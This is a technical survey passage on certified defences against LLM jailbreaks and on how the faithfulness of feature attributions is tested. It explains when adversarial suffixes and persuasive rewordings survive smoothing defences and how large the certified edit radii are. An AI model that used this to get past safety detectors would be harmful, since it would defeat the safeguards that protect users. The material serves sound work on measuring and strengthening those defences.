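The Gaussian smoothing proof assumed nothing about the network or the attacker. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever $k$ or more characters of the suffix differ from the original. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a single copy gets a safe response. For a k-unstable suffix, $\alpha$ is at least the probability that the random changes hit $k$ or more suffix characters. The copies are independent, so the number of safe responses $T$ follows a binomial distribution, and the vote is safe with probability

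$$P(T\ge N/2)=\sum_{j\ge N/2}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}.$$

With five copies and a 0.8 chance that enough characters change in each, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five safe responses are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328. The majority vote is therefore safe with probability 0.94.

The assumption is very strong because it covers every string that differs from the suffix in at least $k$ places, and some of those strings may themselves be working attacks. If two suffixes of the same length both work for one request and differ in at least $k$ characters, neither is k-unstable. Random changes to one would almost never produce the other, so the defence might still work well, but the proof would no longer apply.

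Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, replace the assumption with a weaker one. They call a suffix "(k, ε)-unstable" if the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ once the defence has randomly changed $k$ or more suffix characters. The lower bound on $\alpha$ is then multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$. If attacks still succeed after such changes 20% of the time, $\alpha$ in the example falls to $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, and the guaranteed probability for the vote falls from 0.94 to 0.75.

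The original assumption was about a set of strings, while the revised one is about a perturbation distribution. Someone therefore has to measure $\varepsilon$ for that distribution. Kumarappan and Mehrotra did so with attack suffixes for Llama2, a model with 7 billion parameters. The attack success rate decayed roughly exponentially with the number $k$ of changed characters and levelled off above zero:

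$$\text{scattered characters: } 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

$$\text{one consecutive block: } 0.165\,e^{-0.112k}+0.043$$

If an operator accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$, scattered changes have to hit at least 6 suffix characters, but a block has to cover at least 28. In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes only 24, so a block can never cover enough of the suffix. Scattered changes hit at least 6 suffix characters in about 98% of copies, which gives $\alpha\ge0.93$. A vote over three copies is then safe with probability above 0.98.

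That calculation uses fitted curves that average over many attack strings, but the vote formula requires the value of $\varepsilon$ for the string the attacker uses. Suppose attacks survive 20% of the time on average. If every string survives 20% of the time, raising the number of copies from 5 to 51 lifts the guarantee from 0.75 to about 0.98. But if a fifth of the strings always survive and the rest never do, the vote stops only about 80% of attacks, no matter how many copies it uses.

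The type of attack also matters. Gibberish suffixes depend on exact characters, so a few changes usually break them. Other attacks rephrase the request persuasively, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that their success rates generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher. They tested only two models, both with 7 billion parameters, and recommend refitting the curve for each model and attack.

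### Certificates for every edit up to a given size

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) certify a safety detector without making any assumption about how attacks fail. The detector is a language model that judges whether a prompt is harmful. Its smoothed score is the average of its verdicts over noisy versions of the prompt, and the system flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

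Their method works for any smoothing distribution whose probabilities can be calculated. As in the Gaussian proof, it finds the worst detector that fits the measured score. This detector flags the noisy texts that are most probable under the original prompt relative to the altered one. Finding it is a fractional knapsack problem, which a simple sorting procedure solves exactly.

The result is easiest to see for noise that masks each token with probability $\beta$. If the attacker has changed $d$ tokens, the original and altered prompts give the same noisy text only when the noise masks all $d$ of them, which has probability $\beta^d$. If the score was $p_A$ before the attack, the score after it is at least

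$$p_A-(1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta=0.25$ and a perfect score of 1, the guaranteed score is 0.25 after one edit and 0.0625 after two. A majority vote requires a score above 0.5, so it could not certify even one edit.

Chen and colleagues get useful numbers because their threshold is far lower. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold and gives its value as $4.6\times10^{-5}$. The system therefore flags a prompt if at least about one in 22,000 of its noisy versions looks harmful. On AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, the average certificate for GPT-4o covers 2.02 replaced tokens when the noise swaps tokens for random ones. For Llama-3-8B, the average certificate covers a suffix of 6.41 tokens.

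The suffix figures depend heavily on the noise level and the threshold. For masking noise with $\beta=0.1$, the formula's limit is 4 suffix tokens even for a perfect detector, and the measured average is 3.87. For $\beta=0.5$, the limit is 14 and the average is 12.35. The low threshold also requires a lot of computation, because if the score after an attack is only just above $\tau$, the system needs about 65,000 noisy copies for a 95% chance of seeing even one flagged. The detector must also raise almost no false alarms on noisy versions of harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues wrote very cautious instructions for it and report no false positives on several collections of ordinary requests.

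These certificates do not directly cover what a chat model will write. The same method could in principle certify the model's responses, but Chen and colleagues warn that the bound may be too weak to be practical.

### Hiding tokens

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, use a version of random token deletion that stops the model from attending to the deleted tokens. Each copy of the prompt keeps a random selection of the user's tokens and all of the application's fixed text. They fine-tune the model to handle the missing tokens, then take a majority vote across the copies. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 token edits against the strongest search-based attack they tried, and 94.1% accuracy on harmless inputs.

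The proof does not support that radius. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a copy hides every token the attacker changed. The theorem requires the leading answer to beat the runner-up by a margin of more than $1-2\rho$, but the proof gives a threshold of $2(1-\rho)$, which is larger by 1. With 70% of the tokens kept, $\rho=0.3$ for a single changed token, so the margin would have to exceed 1.4. No margin can exceed 1, so the method certifies no edits at this setting. Even the theorem's condition would allow at most 7 edits with the 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence that Cheng and colleagues use.

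Keeping fewer tokens does allow a valid certificate. If each copy keeps 10 of a prompt's 100 user tokens, the corrected condition allows up to 6 edits when the vote is almost unanimous. But at that retention rate, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 34.2%, compared with 67.9% at 70% retention.

### Text together with an image

Some models read text and images together, and the combination can be harmful even if each part is harmless alone. Delattre and colleagues certify a detector for such combinations against an attacker who adds up to $d$ tokens to the text and also changes the image by up to $\epsilon$ in L2 norm. They prove that certifying the text and the image separately is not enough, because an attacker can stay within both separate limits and still violate the joint one. This happens because both changes reduce the same margin in the detector's score.

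The average certificate covers a suffix of 3.07 tokens. If the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average falls to 0.33 tokens. With one added token, the average image radius is 3.76, slightly below the 3.99 for an attacker who changes only the image. At five or more added tokens, almost no examples have a certificate, even if the image is unchanged. These averages exclude examples that no method certified, so they would be lower over the whole collection.

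The low threshold also inflates the image radius. At threshold $\tau$, the radius for an image alone is $\sigma(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau))$. With noise $\sigma=1$, an image whose noisy copies are flagged only half the time has a radius of 3.9, compared with zero under a majority vote.

### Certified edits beside realistic rewordings

| Certificate | Changes covered | Average size |
|---|---|---|
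| Kumarappan and Mehrotra | Suffixes that usually fail after $k$ random character changes | Any suffix that fits this description |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o | Tokens replaced anywhere | 2.02 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Suffix | 6.41 tokens |
| Cheng and colleagues, 70% of tokens kept | Tokens replaced anywhere | 14.6 tokens reported, none supported |
| Delattre and colleagues | Suffix and image change | 3.07 tokens |
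| Delattre and colleagues | Tokens replaced anywhere and image change | 0.33 tokens |

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 15-token prompt has about a trillion variants that differ from it in exactly two places, but most ordinary rewordings are not among them. "How do I reset my password?" and "I'm locked out of my account, what now?" are requests for much the same help, but they share hardly any tokens. Suffix certificates cover no rewording of the request itself, and the average suffix lengths they certify are well below the 20 tokens that Chen and colleagues describe as usual in practical attacks.

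A better proof would not help much, because the number of edits is a poor measure of how much a request's meaning changes. Changing one word turns "how to make a bomb" into "how to make a cake", so a good detector should have a radius of zero on that request. Chen and colleagues estimate that, because of cases like this, even human judgement would reach an average radius of only 2.12 tokens on AdvBench. GPT-4o reaches 2.02, which is close to that limit, though the gap is wider on collections of longer requests.

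Another approach is to smooth with rewordings instead of character noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the choice of random transformation as a key design decision and uses transformations that preserve meaning, because character noise reduces ordinary performance too much. A certificate is harder to obtain for this approach because the knapsack method needs the probability of every noisy text under both the original and the altered prompt. These probabilities are easy to calculate for masking, but for paraphrases they depend on the paraphrasing system.

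### Bounds over a distribution of prompts

For a distribution of prompts, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently and sees $x$ bad responses. The upper limit $u$ is the failure rate at which a result of $x$ or fewer would have probability $\alpha/2$:

$$\sum_{j\le x}\frac{n!}{j!\,(n-j)!}\;u^{j}(1-u)^{n-j}=\alpha/2.$$

The lower limit solves the matching equation for $x$ or more bad responses. The interval between the two limits contains the true rate with at least $1-\alpha$ confidence. If $x=0$, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$. For 1,000 prompts without a failure, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.37%. (The 0.3% in the earlier example is a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% on one side.) The interval is valid for any model, but only for the distribution that produced the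 prompts.

LLMCert-B, a method from 2024, applies these intervals to counterfactual bias. It takes a fixed set of prompts that differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as whether an engineer is a man or a woman, and a classifier checks whether the responses treat the groups alike. The random part is a passage of instructions placed before every prompt in the set. It combines a handwritten jailbreak with extra instructions, each inserted with a fixed probability and in random order. These ingredients are design choices, and the insertion probability alone makes a large difference. With two possible extra instructions, 81% of the insertion points stay empty at an insertion probability of 0.1, compared with 25% at 0.5.

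*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing such distributions. The user specifies how to assemble random prompts and judge the responses, and the software computes the bound. LLMCert-B's test can be written as a short program in this language, so a reader can see and change the distribution.

In one of their own tests, models that read images answer questions about driving scenes. A program draws the scenes at random, using weights set by its author. The models always choose their most likely next token, so only the choice of scene is random. In one task, the road is clear for a right turn and the model must say whether the turn is possible. Over 200 scenes in clear weather, the 95% interval for Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 0.78 to 0.88. In heavy rain it was 0.03 to 0.10.

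Chaudhary and colleagues report results for clear weather and rain separately, which makes the failure in rain obvious. A single distribution covering both could hide it. If nine scenes in ten had clear weather, the measured rates of 83.2% in clear weather and 6.0% in rain would combine to about 75%, while an even split would give 45%. The harder condition also varies. Another model, Llava, did better in rain when asked whether it had to brake, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.71 compared with 0.19 to 0.30 in clear weather.

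### The randomness in the model's own responses

A language model normally samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a safe response one time and an unsafe one another time. A test that takes one response per prompt can't separate this randomness from the effect of which prompts were chosen. In another experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues treat the two separately. For each prompt, an external program called Beaver computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability, over all possible responses, that the model will not reveal private data. Lumos then averages these bounds over 50 random prompts and adds a margin for sampling error.

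Each prompt is a random passage of jailbreak instructions followed by a request for someone's email address. The researchers chose the distribution of these passages. Averaged over ten such tests, the probability of keeping the address private was between 0.39 and 0.90 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and between 0.52 and 0.76 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With one sampled response per prompt, the interval for both models was 0.94 to 0.99.

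For each model, the two intervals do not overlap, although the prompts come from the same distributions. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the single responses reflect only the model's default decoding scheme, the rule for picking tokens, whereas Beaver considers all possible responses. Their headline claim that the Qwen model has at least a 24% chance of revealing an email address is based on all possible responses. Under the default scheme, the chance is 1% to 6%. The lower range applies to an operator who keeps the default settings, but someone who can change them may be able to get closer to the higher range.

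*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prompt, so the only randomness is in how the model's tokens are sampled. The probability of each token depends on the model's weights and on settings such as the temperature, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens. The tester sets the temperature in an evaluation, and whoever runs the model sets it in deployment.

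Clopper–Pearson intervals work here too, but harmful responses from a well-trained model can be so rare that a sample contains none and the lower limit is 0. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses instead of relying on random samples. They treat the possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, where the probability of a branch is the product of its token probabilities. Once the beginning of a response counts as harmful, every continuation does too, so the whole probability of that branch goes into the lower bound. The model's internal activations guide the search towards harmful branches. Poor guidance would lower the bound, but the bound would still hold with certainty rather than at some confidence level.

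In one test, Microsoft's Phi-4 received a request for dangerous ingredients, and the judge counted any response that contained one of three forbidden terms as harmful. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response. The upper Clopper–Pearson limit was about 0.26, which is what 12 harmless responses out of 12 would give. The search produced these lower bounds, with the model restricted to its ten likeliest tokens at each step:

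| Temperature | Lower bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | $3.6\times10^{-34}$ |
| 0.6 | $8.4\times10^{-23}$ |
| 0.8 | $1.4\times10^{-17}$ |
| 1.0 | $2.3\times10^{-14}$ |

At temperature 1.0, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from $2.3\times10^{-14}$ to 0.26, a range of thirteen orders of magnitude. The lower bound proves that the model can produce a forbidden term, but a probability near that bound would hardly matter, even over billions of requests. The rise in the lower bound with temperature doesn't prove that the true probability rises equally fast, because the search may find more of the harmful branches at some settings. When a small Llama model was asked about robbing a bank, the lower bound was higher at temperature 0.4 than at 1.0.

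## Feature attributions and the tests of their faithfulness

A feature attribution explains one output of a model by giving each input feature a number for its influence on that output. A bank might find, for example, that missed payments contributed 2.1 to an applicant's risk score and income 0.3. Most attribution methods perturb the input to calculate these numbers, and most tests of faithfulness perturb it again to check them, often in a different way, so the choice of perturbation distribution can affect both the attributions and the test results.

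### A local fit depends on where it samples

LIME, a popular method from 2016, perturbs an input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, whose weights are the explanation. The original version switches features on and off and counts samples close to the input more heavily in the fit. A variant called C-LIME adds Gaussian noise instead.

Suppose the model computes $f(x)=x^3$ and we want to explain its output at $x=0$. We draw noise $\xi$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ and fit a line $w\xi$ by least squares. The best slope is

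$$w=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\xi f(\xi)]}{\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\xi^4]}{\sigma^2}=\frac{3\sigma^4}{\sigma^2}=3\sigma^2.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ the slope is 0.03, which suggests that $x$ hardly matters, but with $\sigma=1$ it is 3. The gradient, which is the slope at the point itself, is exactly 0, and all three numbers are correct.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods follow this pattern. Each fits a linear model to the original one over some distribution of perturbed inputs, and the methods differ only in that distribution and in how they measure the mismatch. At $x=2$, four of them give these results for $x^3$:

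| Method | Inputs it uses | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Only $x=2$ | 12 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=1$ | Gaussian noise around 2 | 15 |
| Integrated Gradients | Every value from 0 to 2 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 2 and 0 | 8 |

The gradient and SmoothGrad results are slopes. The other two are changes in the output relative to its value at an input of 0, so the Integrated Gradients result of 8 is an average slope of 4 multiplied by the input value of 2. The input of 0, usually called the baseline, is also a choice, and a different baseline would give a different attribution.

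### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a model with $d$ features, we need a value $v(S)$ for every set of features $S$. This is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the method fills in the others from data. As *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out, feature $j$ then receives

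$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big],$$

which is its average effect over all the orders in which the features could take their actual values.

The formula does not specify how to fill in the missing features. Independent replacement draws them from the data without regard to the features in $S$, while conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the input on those features. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Both features average 0, and we want to explain the output for an input where both are 1.

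| Features kept | $v$, independent | $v$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$** | **1 and 0** | **0.5 and 0.5** |

Only the row for $x_2$ differs. Under the conditional rule, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so $x_2$ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

The case for independent replacement is that it describes the function the model computes. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) explains that it can be read causally, as showing what happens to the prediction when someone sets a feature to a given value. A developer deciding which input to repair needs this information, since changing $x_2$ alone would not change the prediction. Independent replacement may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version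 that draws every missing feature separately as the clearest.

The objection is that independent replacement tests the model on inputs that never occur, such as $x_1=1$ with $x_2=0$. A second model that computes $11x_1-10x_2$ agrees with the first on every real input, because $x_1=x_2$ there. Independent replacement assigns its features 11 and −10, while conditional replacement again gives 0.5 and 0.5. The 11 and −10 correctly describe the function, but the two models differ only on inputs that never occur. Training data cannot determine a model's behaviour on those inputs, and a developer who wanted to hide something could make a model answer differently on them.

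So the replacement rule should depend on the question. An auditor who wants to know whether a credit score carries information about ethnicity has reason to prefer the conditional rule, because a model can use postcodes as a substitute without reading ethnicity. An auditor who wants to know which fields the model reads should prefer the independent rule. Conditional replacement also requires estimating how the features depend on one another, which can introduce errors.

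### No free lunch

Han and colleagues prove a theorem about all explanations of this kind. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple models from which the explanation comes, for example all linear models, and let $\ell(f,g,x)$ be the error of a simple model $g$ at input $x$. The distance from $f$ to the class is the smallest worst-case error that any member can achieve over all inputs:

$$d(f,\mathcal{G})=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x).$$

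By the theorem, however accurate an explanation is on one neighbourhood of an input, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$.

The proof uses the input in the domain where the explanation's error is largest. The second neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to that point. The largest error on this line is therefore the largest error anywhere, which can't be smaller than the best worst-case error of the class.

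The theorem tells us little about nearby inputs, as the example of $x^3$ shows. The line with slope 0.03 is accurate to within 0.018 for all $x$ between −0.3 and 0.3. If the domain runs from −1 to 1, the best line has a worst error of 0.25, so the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.25 somewhere. If the domain runs from −10 to 10, this lower bound rises to 250, although the function near 0 has not changed. The theorem doesn't limit how far away the second neighbourhood reaches. It also concerns only the largest error there, and the average error could be much smaller. It therefore rules out an explanation that is accurate everywhere, unless the model is as simple as the explanation, but it doesn't show that two neighbourhoods of practical interest must conflict.

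An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence for such a conflict. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 demographic, economic and health features, and explained 100 of its predictions with seven methods. They then applied two common kinds of perturbation to the features that each explanation ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is right. LIME, a Shapley method, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best when the researchers set these features to zero, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added Gaussian noise instead.

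This reversal doesn't require a complicated model. For $f=3x_1+x_2$ at the input $(1, 10)$, setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 3, and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 10. Under noise with standard deviation 1, the typical changes are 3 and 1. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first and does better on the noise test, while Occlusion ranks $x_2$ first and does better on the zeroing test. Because the model is linear, $d(f,\mathcal{G})=0$ and the theorem does not predict any failure. The rankings differ only because they measure the effects of different perturbations.

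Han and colleagues recommend choosing methods that would recover the original model exactly if that model were simple enough. For continuous data, this favours methods that add noise over those that zero out features. They leave the amount of noise to be chosen according to the context.

### Tests that perturb the input

Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, states its perturbation distribution openly. Let $s$ be the model's score for the output in question and $\phi$ the list of attributions. The tester draws a perturbation $I$ from a chosen distribution $\mu$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change that the attributions predict with the change that occurs:

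$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower is better. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, give the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity:

$$\phi^*=\big(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(s(x)-s(x-I))\big].$$

This depends on $\mu$, so whoever chooses the test distribution also determines which explanation wins. For $x^3$ at 0, the formula gives $3\sigma^2$ again, the same slope as the least-squares fit. The infidelity of any slope $w$ is $w^2\sigma^2-6w\sigma^4+15\sigma^6$, which yields the following scores:

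| Explanation | Test with $\sigma=0.1$ | Test with $\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0 (gradient) | 0.000015 | 15 |
| Slope 0.03 | 0.000006 | 14.8 |
| Slope 3 | 0.088 | 6 |

The slope of 3 is by far the worst explanation in the test with little noise and by far the best in the other.

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two tests of rationales for language models. A rationale is a set of words that supposedly explains the model's output. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the tester deletes the rationale, and a large drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester deletes everything else, and a small drop is better. A rationale can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a film review contains the words "awful" and "boring", and either is enough for the model to classify it as negative. The rationale "awful" then has excellent sufficiency but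 poor comprehensiveness, because "boring" keeps the score high when the tester deletes "awful".

Deletion and insertion curves extend these tests to a whole ranking of features. In a deletion test, the tester replaces the pixels of an image from highest attribution to lowest, a batch at a time, and plots the model's score. If the ranking is good, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. In an insertion test, the tester starts from a blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. The replacement value is again a baseline, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that how attribution methods rank against each other under both tests is highly sensitive to it.

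In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared three attribution methods on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They used a deletion test, in which lower scores are better, and replaced pixels first with uniform noise and then with a blurred version of the image.

| Attribution method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
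| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Relevance propagation goes from last place to first. Both replacements are common in the literature, so a researcher could report either result without raising suspicion. Wickstrøm and colleagues then deliberately searched for favourable settings. Their search covered 18 combinations of three ways to replace pixels, three batch sizes, and whether to normalise the attributions. On a collection of chest X-rays, they found settings for each of the three methods that put it first. On ImageNet photographs, Saliency stayed ahead in all the comparisons they report, but the choice of settings could shrink its lead over KernelSHAP from 3.8 points to less than half a point.

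Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination and averaging the ranks, which makes it harder to select one favourable setting. Averaging also amounts to assuming a uniform distribution over the combinations that the tester thought to include, and they warn that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier. Across four datasets, relevance propagation averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and Saliency 0.41, on a scale where 0 is best. The ranks varied so much between settings that these averages are a poor guide to any particular one.

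Some tests don't use a perturbation distribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, describes one that checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output at the input being explained and its output at a reference input. Methods that guarantee this sum pass automatically. In the example with the duplicate feature, credits of 1 and 0 and credits of 0.5 and 0.5 both pass, so the test doesn't distinguish between them.

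### Inputs unlike anything in training

A photograph with half its pixels painted grey is off-distribution, unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's score drops in a deletion test, the test can't show whether the missing pixels mattered or the model reacted to the grey patches.

To measure the size of this problem, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, built a network whose correct attributions they knew. They set all 675,033 weights by hand so that the network counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most frequent colour. Training a network on artificial data would not have been enough, since in one of their trials a trained network labelled every training image correctly while ignoring some of the objects that were supposed to determine the label.

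They made two versions of the hand-built network. One ignores colours it was not designed for. The other has extra channels that respond to unfamiliar colours and disturb the count unpredictably, in imitation of a trained network's behaviour on strange inputs. Zhang and colleagues then ranked attribution methods by three perturbation tests and compared each ranking with the ranking by agreement with the known answer. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. (Sensitivity-N, the third test, checks whether the attributions of a group of features match the effect of removing them.)

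| Test | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Reacts to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The network's reaction to unfamiliar colours made the insertion ranking almost worthless. Even without this reaction, insertion agreed only moderately with the known answer, so unfamiliar inputs cannot be its only weakness. The effect may well be larger or smaller in a real network, since Zhang and colleagues chose how theirs would malfunction.

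The attribution methods themselves also depend on the baseline, as tests on the same network show. The images have a dark grey background with colour values of 20, 20 and 20. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion passed a test of agreement with the known answer when they used this grey as their baseline, but failed with pure black, a common default that differs by only 20 steps out of 255. LIME's result depended on the software that divided the image into regions, because LIME gives all pixels in a region the same attribution. Real photographs have no background colour that a network provably ignores, so the right baseline can't be found this way. For such cases, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, a 2026 study of flood detection, cites a recommendation to choose a baseline that fits the purpose of the explanation.

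### Retraining on damaged images

Hooker and colleagues proposed the RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) test in 2019 to avoid off-distribution inputs. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the modified training images. The modified test images then come from the same distribution as the new network's training data. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the removed pixels carried information that the task needs.

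*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) raises the objection that the retrained network is not the one that needed explaining. In the example with the duplicate feature, the original model reads only $x_1$. If we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model can learn to read $x_2$ instead and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then count $x_1$ as unimportant, although the original model depends on it entirely. The test measures whether information is available in the data, which may differ from what a given model uses.

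Removing pixels can also leave information behind. Suppose one class of images has its object on the left and another has it on the right. An attribution method that correctly marks the object produces a hole on the left or on the right, and the new network can read the class from the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this effect "class information leakage" and finds that it is significant for popular methods on real data. The paper's remedy, ROAD, fills the hole with noisy values calculated from the remaining pixels. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), this effectively prevents the network from recognising the shape of the hole.

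Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, altered finished attribution maps without consulting the model or the data. Such processing can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the maps' ROAR scores. The same problem appears with ROAD. Across three image collections, blurrier maps tended to score better. A higher ROAR score is therefore not enough to show that one attribution contains more information about the model than another.

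### The same explainer on two populations

Faithfulness also depends on the base distribution. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines the consistency of an explanation as the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. The other input is drawn from a stated distribution, ideally that of the cases the system will meet. The paper gives the example of an animal recogniser, whose explanations can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

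One test used Adult, a collection of census records, and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The records were split into two populations, with 75% of the lower earners and 25% of the higher earners in the first and the rest in the second. A method called Anchors explains a prediction by a rule, such as a limit on years of education, that nearly always leads to the same answer. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population, at 0.934, while SHAP had the highest in the second, at 0.885.

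These two numbers don't show that explanations work better in the first population. About three quarters of the people in Adult are lower earners, so the split makes the first population about 90% lower earners and the second about half. If the predictions follow these proportions, giving everyone the same empty explanation would give a consistency of $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ in the first population and 0.5 in the second. Relative to these baselines, SHAP's 0.885 is the stronger result.

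Rounding also affects estimates of consistency. SHAP values are consistent by construction, because they add up to the prediction minus a constant. But almost no two people have exactly the same values, so an estimator that relies on matching explanations has almost none to compare. On the Adult dataset, it estimated SHAP's consistency at 0.02 before rounding and 0.95 after coarse rounding.

### Comparisons, assessments and aggregation

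Shanklin and colleagues bring many of these tests into one formula. A faithfulness criterion has a comparison distribution $\nu$, which determines the altered inputs to set beside the original. It has an assessment rule $\ell$, which scores the model's response to each comparison, and an aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big].$$

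Here $e$ is the explanation and each $\omega$ is one comparison. The explanation may affect which comparisons the test makes, as when a tester deletes the words in a rationale, or how the test assesses them, as in infidelity. The formula covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, so it does not cover ROAR. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form and prove that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

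| Criterion | Altered input | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | A random perturbation subtracted | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features at baseline | Score drop, paired with the sum of attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Score drop | One comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top image regions filled with random pixels | Score drop | Mean |
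| Prediction gap, important features | Noise on the top features | Size of the change | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale left | Score kept | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top pixels restored to a blurred image | Score reached | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise on the other features | Size of the change, smaller being better | Mean |

They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings of attributions. Their example is a model with four on-or-off features, whose score is 20 when all four are on. They compare three attributions of this score. For each, the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions. The infidelity test switches off one feature at a time.

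| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one criterion. The one in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its two highest-ranked features leaves a score of just 1 out of 20. The model is the same throughout, and no sampling is involved, so measurement error can't account for the disagreement.

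Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness requirement is incompletely specified. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but the usual forms of explanation don't specify what that claim is. A list of two features might mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. On this view, it is a mistake to look for one correct faithfulness metric, because the explanation's purpose has to determine the claim, which then determines the test.

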